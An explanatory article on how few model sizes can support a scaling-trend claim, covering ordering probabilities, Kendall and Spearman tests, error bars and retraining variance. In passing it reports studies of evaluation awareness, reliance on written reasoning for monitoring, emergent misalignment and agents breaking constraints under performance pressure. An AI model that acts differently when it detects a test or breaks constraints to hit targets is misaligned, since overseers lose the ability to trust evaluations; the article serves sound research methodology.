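# Statistical standards for claiming a scaling trend from few model sizes

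## What is a scaling trend, and what would count as evidence for one?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers often release several sizes under one family name. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) lists Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion. A size series is a set of models that differ mainly in size and take the same test. A scaling trend is a pattern in how performance changes along the series, such as a rise, a fall, or a change of direction partway through.

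Researchers test a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, usually from the end of training. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, so running the same recipe twice produces two different checkpoints. The test is normally a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Each question is called an item, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

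Scaling studies cover few model sizes because each additional size requires another model. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters for this kind of research. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four of these sizes because all Pythia models share their data, training procedure and architecture. The study went no higher than 12 billion parameters because one training run on a model of 30 to 70 billion would have taken 20 to 40 hours of processor time, too much for an experiment that needed many runs.

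Plots of such results usually have a logarithmic size axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 20 billion. One reason is legibility, since on a linear axis that ends at 32 billion, four of the six Qwen3 models would crowd into the left-hand quarter. Some comparisons cover a much wider range. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) tested series that together run from 10^18 to 10^23 training operations, a factor of 100,000.

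Changes in model performance also seem to depend on the ratio between model sizes. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls roughly as a power of the parameter count N. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write this as l(N) ∝ N^(−α) in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Each doubling of N then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α). Benchmark accuracy need not follow such a regular pattern, but a logarithmic axis for N is still suitable, and "per doubling" is a natural unit for the slope.

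### Why the direction matters

People who worry about the failures of future systems cannot test those systems yet, so they examine whether a behaviour increases or decreases with size across existing models.

Monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, as some have proposed, helps only if the answer depends on the written steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, which found that on many tasks larger models depended on those steps less. That would make monitoring less effective with each generation. Xin found the opposite on a puzzle in which a model tracks four boxes through a series of swaps. Xin replaced one step in the model's own reasoning with a wrong one and checked whether the answer followed the edit. The answer followed it 16–18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models and 97–100%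 of the time at 14 billion parameters. Both findings can hold, since beyond a few swaps none of the models could solve Xin's puzzle without writing the steps down. But someone who generalized from only one of the two results would give the wrong advice about monitoring.

Hägele and colleagues used the same model family to study whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making inconsistent blunders. They measured what share of a model's error comes from inconsistency. As Qwen3 models grew, this share fell on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though they call the latter trend noisy. That noisy trend bears most directly on their forecast for capable models doing hard work, but the forecast has other support, including a clearer finding that inconsistency grows with the length of reasoning.

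In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tabulated reported scaling trends in seven risk categories, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In five of the seven, some studies found that models get worse with scale and others found that they get better. Most of the comparisons used two to five sizes from one family. Some of the disagreement must be real, because the studies measured different things with different methods, but we can't tell from the directions alone how much of it is noise.

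### The shapes, defined

The usual names for trends describe how expected performance changes with model size. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) defines expected performance in a study of 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model. The copies differ only in their random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. Let L(s) be the accuracy that the copy with seed s would reach on an unlimited supply of test questions of the same kind. Expected performance, θ, is the average of L(s) over all the seeds one might have used. In a series of model sizes, each size N has its own value, θ(N).

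- A monotone trend: θ(N) never reverses direction as N grows. It may stay level in places, but a completely flat line is no trend.
- Inverse scaling: θ(N) gets worse as N grows. This is the monotone trend that points the unwelcome way.
- U-shaped scaling: θ(N) first falls and then rises.
- Inverted-U scaling: θ(N) first rises and then falls.

"Performance" here means that higher is better. If the measurement is a rate of harmful answers, a rising curve is inverse scaling.

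All four are statements about a curve that nobody observes directly. Each point on a plot is an estimate of that curve from one checkpoint and a limited number of items, so successive points can fall even when the curve is flat, or zigzag when it declines smoothly.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a different definition, under which a task shows inverse scaling for a pair of models whenever the smaller one's accuracy is higher. It cites the Qwen3-VL family's published scores on CountBench, a counting test, which fall from 88.4 to 84.9 to 80.5 as the models grow from 2 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's definition makes that drop inverse scaling, whereas the definition used here treats it as some evidence for inverse scaling. The difference matters because if two models have exactly the same expected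 accuracy, the larger will still score lower nearly half the time. The paper does screen out the most trivial gaps by counting a case only if there are at least 20 shared questions and the smaller model has a net advantage of at least five.

### Three claims that one plot may be used to support

When a researcher shows a falling line and writes "performance decreases with scale", the sentence may carry any of these meanings:

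- These particular checkpoints differ in this order.
- Models trained this way would differ in this order.
- Larger models, not yet tested, will continue the pattern.

The claim about checkpoints is the most modest, and it is enough for some purposes. A company choosing between the 4B and 8B versions of a model will deploy one of those two files and doesn't need to know how a retrained version would perform. But the claim can concern either of two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the report notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark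 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who cite a score care about the wider universe, so they need to account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark.

"Larger models do worse" is usually a claim about training, which requires more evidence than a claim about specific checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, the particular checkpoint tested, from the procedure that produced it. A typical size series has one checkpoint per size, so it contains a single draw from each procedure. Adding benchmark items measures that checkpoint's performance more precisely but doesn't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again.

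The condition "trained this way" also limits the claim. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents under pressure to hit performance targets, comparing two sizes in each of two model families. In the gpt-oss family, going from 20 to 120 billion parameters turned 12.5% of cases from safe to unsafe. In Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and regressed in only 1.2%. A general claim about scale based on one family would have been wrong about the other.

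Safety forecasts need the claim about larger models, but the data support it least directly because it concerns sizes outside the data. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) makes this claim explicitly. The researchers measured how well a simple readout of a model's internal activity separates test prompts from ordinary use, across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported a power law that would allow forecasts for future models. They excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, because they suspected that benchmark material had leaked into those models' training.

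Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objected that most families had contributed only one or two sizes, and looked at more sizes within each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, six Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754 and 0.730. Scores for three Gemma 2 models fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. These results are a good reason to distrust a universal power law, but they are weaker evidence for the specific rises and falls in the Qwen scores, since each of Manek's points is also one checkpoint on a test of 400 items. The dip at 7 billion parameters needs the same scrutiny as the earlier smooth curve.

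A trend measured correctly at the tested sizes can still fail to extrapolate. McKenzie and colleagues, who collected their tasks through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, saw some trends reverse once larger models became available. They concluded that even the direction of a trend found in small models may not hold in large ones.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, false-positive rate, power

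A statistical test for a trend starts from a null hypothesis, here that expected performance is the same at every model size. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Researchers commonly report a trend when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to become broadly harmful after extra training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that its severity rises with model size across 13 models, with a correlation of 0.67 and a p-value of 0.012. If severity were unrelated to size and the test's other assumptions held, about 12 in every 1,000 such studies would find a correlation at least this strong in either direction. This does not mean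 there is a 1.2% chance that severity and size are unrelated. That misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it among both students and experienced researchers.

A small p-value also does not identify which assumption failed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it tests the whole set of assumptions, including the assumption that nobody chose to display the result because it looked striking. Suppose a test on a series of model sizes treats the choice of items as the only source of noise. Its p-value then applies to the claim about checkpoints. If retraining also changes the scores, the p-value can be tiny even when θ(N) has no trend, because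 the checkpoints really do differ, but for reasons other than size.

The false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports a trend when there is none. A valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 keeps it to at most 5%. Judging by eye that a plot shows a decline is also a procedure, and it has a false-positive rate even if nobody has calculated it. The rate also depends on what the researcher was prepared to call a trend. A researcher who decided beforehand to look only for a decline can use a one-sided test, which counts only surprising declines, but one who would also have reported a rise needs a two-sided test.

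Power is the probability that a test detects a real trend of a given size. When power is low, failing to find a trend is little evidence that none exists. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions earlier work that found no significant relationship with model size between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and its own correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion. The earlier null result was compatible with a trend that would be hard to detect in the range tested. Even studies with good power can often disagree. As Greenland and colleagues point out, two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, will both detect it at most 64% of the time.

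### Four scores

In a hypothetical example, a model family has four sizes, each four times as large as the last, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. A researcher scores one checkpoint of each size on a 300-item benchmark.

| Parameters | Correct answers out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 186 | 62% |
| 2 billion | 174 | 58% |
| 8 billion | 180 | 60% |
| 32 billion | 159 | 53% |

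The largest model gets 27 fewer questions right than the smallest. A straight line through the four points falls by 2.5 percentage points for every fourfold increase in size, and would predict a score of 52% for a model with 128 billion parameters. The smaller model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and all five would pass the thresholds that Saxena and colleagues set. However, scores do not fall at every step, since the 8B model gets six more questions right than the 2B model.

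These numbers may or may not show inverse scaling, because several curves could have produced them. Expected performance may decline steadily, with the 8B checkpoint scoring high by chance or the 2B one scoring low. It may be flat at about 58%, with the largest model scoring low because of a poor training run or because the 300 questions happened to be hard for it. It may be level up to 8 billion parameters and drop after that. Or it may follow a U-shaped curve, with the 32B model at the bottom and larger models, which nobody has trained yet, scoring higher.

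## How often does pure noise look like a trend when there are four to eight sizes?

Suppose size has no effect on a task, so the scores of the four models in the example differ only by luck. Four different scores can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each order is then equally likely. With k sizes there are k! orders (k factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k).

Results from four model sizes can come in 24 orders, and only one falls at every step, so noise produces a perfect decline about 4.2% of the time. If a researcher would also have reported a perfect rise, the false-positive rate doubles to 8.3%. No order is more extreme than a perfect rise or decline, so 0.083 is also the smallest two-sided p-value that a test based only on order can give with four sizes, however steep the trend is. With five sizes, the minimum is 2/120, or about 0.017.

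This calculation treats each model as a single observation. It wastes information by ignoring how far apart the scores are and how many questions each score is based on, but it accounts for every kind of chance variation, including an unlucky training run. Tests that use results on individual questions can produce much smaller p-values, but many account only for chance variation in the questions.

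With three sizes, the order of the scores is hardly evidence of a trend. Manek's Gemma 2 scores and the Qwen3-VL results on CountBench, both mentioned in the first section, fall at every step, but noise alone would put three scores in that order one time in six.

### Counting U-shapes

A U-shaped order has its lowest score somewhere between the two ends. Each of the other k − 1 scores goes either to the left or to the right of the lowest one. Those choices determine the whole order, because the scores on the left must fall towards the minimum and those on the right must rise away from it. That gives 2^(k−1) arrangements. Two of them put all the other scores on one side, which is a steady rise or a steady fall, so 2^(k−1) − 2 are U-shaped. The same number are inverted Us.

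| Sizes | Possible orders | Chance of a steady rise or fall | U-shaped orders | Chance of a U or inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.3% | 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% | 14 | 23% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.28% | 30 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.04% | 62 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.005% | 126 | 0.6% |

With four sizes, noise gives a U or an inverted U half the time. Someone willing to report either of those, or a steady rise or fall, would find something to report in 14 of the 24 possible orderings. Even with six sizes, noise produces a fall then a rise (or the reverse) too often for the shape alone to pass a 0.05 cut-off. A formal test of a U-shape also uses the depth of the dip.

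The other ten orders of four scores zigzag. *LLM-Metrics* (2026), a study of whether models' memory of research papers can predict the papers' impact, reports "non-monotonic scaling" across four size groups. Average predictive power went from 0.091 in the smallest models to 0.106, then 0.030, then 0.095 in the largest. The paper suggests that very small models remember too few papers and that other factors outweigh capacity in the large ones. That may be right, but 22 of the 24 orders are non-monotone, so noise alone would usually produce this finding. The dip to 0.030 also comes from a group of only two models.

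### Counting reversals

The scores in the running example also zigzag, from 186 to 174 to 180 to 159, but they look more like a decline than most zigzags do. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, can quantify this. A pair of models is rising if the larger one scored higher and falling if it scored lower. Tau is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which is k(k − 1)/2 for k models. It ranges from −1 for a perfect decline to +1 for a perfect rise. The example has one rising pair and five falling ones, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

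We can again find the exact p-value by counting. Of the 24 possible orders of four scores, one has no pair out of place and three have exactly one, since any of the three neighbouring pairs can be swapped. So 4 of the 24 orders decline at least as consistently as the example, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 and a two-sided one of 0.33. On this evidence alone, the example does not show inverse scaling.

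Environmental scientists use the same count, called the Mann-Kendall test, to look for trends in pollution over time. Its statistic S is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling ones. In *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, Gilbert works through the measurements 10, 15, 14 and 20, which rise where the running example falls and fall where it rises. S is +4 and the probability is 0.167, so Gilbert does not reject the null hypothesis. *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide to Gilbert's method from the US national laboratory PNNL, gives four as the minimum number of measurements. With four measurements, only a perfect order in a direction chosen beforehand reaches 0.05.

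With more sizes, the p-value can be 0.05 or less even when some pairs go against the trend. The next table gives the largest number of these reversals that keeps it within that limit, with the p-value in brackets.

| Sizes | Pairs | Reversals allowed, one-sided | Reversals allowed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 (0.042) | cannot reach 0.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 (0.042) | 0 (0.017) |
| 6 | 15 | 2 (0.028) | 1 (0.017) |
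| 7 | 21 | 4 (0.035) | 3 (0.030) |
| 8 | 28 | 6 (0.031) | 5 (0.031) |

A reversal can involve any two models, including ones far apart in size, so a single stray model can produce as many reversals as the test allows. If scores fall steadily with size across the first seven of eight models but the largest model scores highest of all, that model creates seven reversals, and the one-sided p-value for a decline is 0.054.

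Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, uses the difference d between each model's rank by size and its rank by score: rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)). Squaring d gives large differences extra weight. In the example, rho is −0.8. The same four orders are at least this extreme, so the exact p-value is again 0.17.

Both measures are less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), the Pearson correlation between size and score on one task was +0.41 across 11 models, but −0.31 without one small, old model that scored 1 out of 5. The paper uses Spearman's rho for this reason. Using ranks still doesn't make up for having few models.

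### Why standard software can mislead

By default, many programs approximate the p-value instead of counting orders. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a tutorial for the widely used Python library SciPy, shows the usual method. The software converts rho to t = rho × √((k − 2)/((1 + rho)(1 − rho))) and looks up t in a standard distribution that is correct for large samples.

This approximation can be badly wrong for a short series of sizes. If the models are in perfect order, rho is 1 or −1, the formula divides by zero, and the p-value comes out as 0. The exact two-sided value for four models is 0.083. If five models have one neighbouring pair swapped, rho is 0.9 and the approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037. The exact value is 10/120, or 0.083, so a result that should miss the cut-off passes it. In the running example, the approximation gives 0.20, while the exact two-sided value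 is 0.33.

The error is sometimes smaller. In the tutorial's example, with seven liver samples, the one-sided p-value is 0.040 by the shortcut and 0.046 by the exact method. Still, SciPy's reference page describes the default p-value as accurate only above 500 observations, and no series of model sizes has nearly that many.

Kendall's tau is safer in SciPy, which can compute its exact p-value if there are no ties. With ties, SciPy has to use a normal approximation, and such approximations vary. PNNL's version moves S one unit towards zero before dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.09 for four models in perfect order. Without that adjustment, the p-value is 0.04, which is below the smallest exact two-sided p-value possible with four models.

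A permutation test solves this by recalculating the correlation for every possible order and counting how many correlations are at least as extreme as the observed one. It also works with ties, and a computer can quickly check all 40,320 orders of eight sizes.

### When the orders are not equally likely

These counts assume that, without a trend, every order is equally likely. This requires both expected performance and noise to be the same at every size. If the smallest of four models varies far more between training runs than the others, it will almost always come first or last. The probability of a perfect decline then doubles from 1/24 to 1/12, because the smallest model must come first (probability 1/2) and the other three must fall in order (1/6).

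Testing every model on the same benchmark does less harm than one might expect, because a hard sample of questions that lowers every score by about the same amount doesn't change the models' order. Noise is more likely to look like a trend when models close in size resemble each other more than models far apart in size do.

Scores from checkpoints saved at successive points in one training run are normally correlated. Each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before, so a lucky checkpoint tends to precede another lucky one. In an extreme case, each score equals the previous score plus an independent step that is equally likely to go up or down. Eight checkpoints involve seven steps, and all seven go the same way with probability 2/2^7, or 1.6%, which is over 300 times the 0.005% for independent scores. A U or inverted U turns up 9.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for independent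 scores. Twenty checkpoints from one run therefore don't amount to twenty independent observations, and they can't replace a size series in which each model had its own run.

A study of change over time has the same problem. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) applies the Mann-Kendall test to an activity ratio that declined at every step across ten snapshots of a network of AI agents. If the snapshots were independent, noise would produce a perfect rise or fall once in 1.8 million cases. If the ratio drifted in random steps, the chance would be one in 256. The paper does not estimate the correlation between snapshots and rightly treats its p-value as descriptive.

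*Inference for Monotone Functions Under Short and Long Range Dependence* (Bagchi, Banerjee and Stoev, 2018) constructs confidence intervals for a monotone trend when the noise is correlated, whether the correlation is short-lived or persistent. If it is short-lived, the theory for independent data still applies once the variance of a single error is replaced by a sum that also includes its covariances with all the other errors. But the paper's theory is for long series, such as the 150-year temperature record that is one of its motivating examples. Eight scores are far too few for estimating how the errors depend on each other.

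### Size trends in recent papers

Researchers often pool several model families to get more observations. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) had 17 models answer 236 expert-written questions on language and literature, and counted each model once when correlating score with size. Spearman's rho was 0.68, with a p-value of 0.0026. But three of the models were commercial ones whose sizes are secret, so the researchers had to assign them sizes, and those three got the highest scores. Among the 14 models with published sizes, none of the correlations was significant at the 0.05 level.

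The 14 models also come in only eight sizes, so they provide less evidence about size than 14 models of different sizes would. Three are versions of the same 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and their scores range from 2.7% to 49.1%, depending on their training after the initial text-prediction stage. With that much variation at a single size, a real size trend could easily go undetected, so the null result is weak evidence too. Foster and colleagues argue that models acquire linguistic skills piecemeal, partly because they found no significant link between size and the number of partly correct answers. That correlation was 0.04 with all 17 models and 0.51 (p = 0.064) with the 14, which is too unstable to support much.

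Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, sorted 23 models from seven families into six small, eleven medium and six large ones. They compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which is closely related to Kendall's test. It pairs every model in one group with every model in the other and counts how often the model from each group scores higher. No comparison between medium and large models was significant, which they took as a possible sign of diminishing returns. They concluded that language ability tends to stabilize at moderate sizes.

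Their scores don't support that reading. Averaging the five language tests in their tables gives 58% for the small models, 62% for the medium ones and 71% for the large ones, so the second gain is about twice the first. The large models scored higher than the medium ones in 52 of the 66 pairings. With so few models, the p-value of 0.062 is inconclusive. Their regression does support a weaker claim, that recall of facts improves faster with size than language ability does.

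Qwen2.5 is the only family in the study with six sizes. Its language score has one reversal, between the 7B and 14B models, for an exact two-sided p-value of 0.017. Its score for recalled facts has two reversals and a p-value of 0.056. Language ability, which supposedly levels off, therefore passes the test for a trend, while factual recall, which supposedly keeps growing, narrowly fails it. The two scores differ by only one reversed pair of models, so this contrast shouldn't be given much weight. A significant rise over the whole range also doesn't show that language ability keeps improving above 7 billion parameters.

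Counting each answer as an observation makes p-values extremely small. *How do Scaling Laws Apply to Knowledge Graph Engineering Tasks?* (2025) compares four size groups on tasks involving structured databases of facts, and reports p-values as low as 7 × 10^−122. An exact test that shuffled whole models between four groups would need at least about 200 models to produce a p-value that small, so the paper's test almost certainly counted individual answers. Such a p-value is strong evidence that these particular checkpoints differ, but much weaker evidence of an effect of size.

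## How noisy is a single score, and what does its error bar leave out?

Each accuracy in the running example comes from 300 questions, and a different 300 would have given a somewhat different accuracy. This variation is called item sampling error. If a model would get a share p of all similar questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between the score and p. For a score of 60% on 300 questions, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 2.8 percentage points. The other three scores have almost the same standard error.

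An error bar usually extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval runs from 56.5% to 67.5% for the smallest model and from 47.4% to 58.6% for the largest. Two such intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, as these do, so the common practice of reading overlap as a sign of chance is too strict. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is √(2.8² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points. The nine-point gap is 2.2 times that, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.025.

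The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from an endless supply of similar ones, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because their questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For groups of m questions whose results have correlation r, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If the example's 300 questions came from 60 passages with five questions each, and r were 0.3, the standard error would be 4.2 points instead of 2.8.

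Miller's correction also handles groups of unequal size. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score. It then sums these products, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. The correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

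### Comparing two sizes question by question

When two models answer the same questions, treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty about the difference. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' results on each question and analysing those differences. If a and b are the models' results on one question, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

Var(A − B) = [Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)]/n.

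The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the models tend to find the same questions hard.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the numerator is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, minus the square of the gap in accuracy. Suppose that in the running example the 0.5B model alone is right on 57 questions and the 32B model alone on 30. The standard error of the difference is then √((87/300 − 0.09²)/300), or 3.1 points, and the p-value for the nine-point gap falls from 0.025 to 0.003. The two-point rise from 2B to 8B is still well within chance, at about two-thirds of a standard error if the amount of disagreement is similar.

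Calculating a paired standard error requires question-level results, which papers often omit. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score, so the second can be used to estimate the first. The two are equal when both models have the same accuracy and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Wang concentrated on pairs with similar scores, so this estimate may be too low when comparing the smallest and largest models in a long size series.

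### When the benchmark is small

The 1.96 in the usual error bar comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on benchmarks with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 benchmarks for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and smaller benchmarks did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

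The failure is most obvious at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, p(1 − p) is zero and the error bar has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the error bar on a single score. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that possible accuracy. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the distribution for the true accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For 20 out of 20, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 84% to 99.9%.

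For paired comparisons and grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that include the correlations. Methods based on the central limit theorem fell short in both settings, even with the correction for grouped questions. The simulations favoured the Bayesian methods because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution those methods assumed. But when the researchers changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

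In the running example, a score of 62% on 300 questions, the Wilson interval is 56.4% to 67.3%, almost the same as before. The choice of interval matters more in safety work, where a study may test 50 prompts per model and find no harmful answers from the smallest one. The standard error bar for that model would have zero width, so even one harmful answer from the next model would look like a real increase.

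### Answers, prompts and judges

A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. With one answer per question, the variance p(1 − p)/n already includes this randomness. Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. If the chance of a right answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, these parts would be 1/12 and 1/6 respectively, so two-thirds of the variance would come from the answers. Averaging four answers per question would then halve the total variance and cut the standard error in the example from 2.8 to 2.0 points.

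Making the model always choose its most likely next word doesn't have the same benefit. It removes the randomness but turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, so scores vary more from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance from the choice of questions.

Some papers rerun a fixed model on fixed questions and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. This includes the randomness of the answers but leaves out item sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks it repeated and correctly warns against using that figure to compare models. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reran three models on 30 problems from AIME,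 a mathematics contest. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. If a model's chances of solving each problem were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the choice of 30 problems would add a standard error of 5.3 points.

Prompt wording is another source of variation, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. This range is small, but it can exceed the item sampling error on a benchmark with thousands of questions. When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader can matter much more. In Messing's safety example, terms involving the grader accounted for 73% of the variance. Across the safety and political-ideology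 examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

A wording or grader can distort a scaling trend if it affects scores at some model sizes more than others, but shifting every model's score equally leaves the trend unchanged. *WMIP* (2026), a test of whether models can keep track of changing numbers, limited answers to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 30 with one wording and 27 out of 30 with another, because the limit cut off every response to the first wording. If larger models in a series gave longer answers, a limit like this could produce convincing inverse scaling with no loss of ability. Adding test questions would shrink the error bars without correcting the false trend.

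### Training the same model again

All the error bars so far describe one checkpoint. Expected performance, θ(N), is an average over training runs, and a single run may land above or below it. If τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs, the variance of a plotted score is approximately

τ² + p(1 − p)/n.

The usual error bar contains only the second term. With one run per size, the question-level data cannot reveal τ.

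The missing variance in a comparison of two sizes is 2τ² if τ is the same at both. The next table adds this variance to the paired comparison of the smallest and largest models in the running example. The last column is calculated for ten times as many questions with the same pattern of results.

| τ, in points | Standard error of the gap, 300 questions | Two-sided p-value for the nine-point gap | Standard error of the gap, 3,000 questions |
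|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.008 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.09 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 7.1 |

So a lot depends on whether τ is closer to one point or five. The best public evidence across sizes comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 models to the Pythia family. Together with the originals, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the training batches.

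The results are fairly reassuring about strong trends. Plots of the median and the middle half of the runs show consistent accuracy at each size, and larger models reliably beat smaller ones on tasks where they did better than guessing. But the largest model is 29 times the size of the smallest, and accuracy rises with size, as usual, so the study provides less evidence about whether a dip of two or three points would survive retraining.

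Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5 between runs of the same size. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two such runs would choose the same option about 62% of the time. Another run of a small model would therefore also miss many of the questions that the first run got right and a large model got wrong.

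Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one task. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked. With only one run per size, there would have been a one in five chance that the largest model was one of these outliers, and a low score at the largest size looks like the start of inverse scaling.

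Testing such a model on more tasks would not have exposed the problem. Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on four tasks so that each task had a variance of 1 across the runs at each size, then averaged each run's four scores. If a run's scores on the four tasks were unrelated, the average would have a variance of 0.25. The actual variance was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes and 0.98 at the largest, so a run that scored poorly on one task tended to score poorly on the others. A decline on all four tasks at the largest size may therefore come from a single unlucky run.

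Other work suggests that τ varies greatly with the task and the kind of training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times. The runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, but their scores on the grammar test BLiMP spread over 1.6 points. The method being studied appeared to lower the BLiMP score with one seed and raise it with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, a short extra stage of training, changing only the seed. The runs differed by roughly twice the item sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question benchmark.

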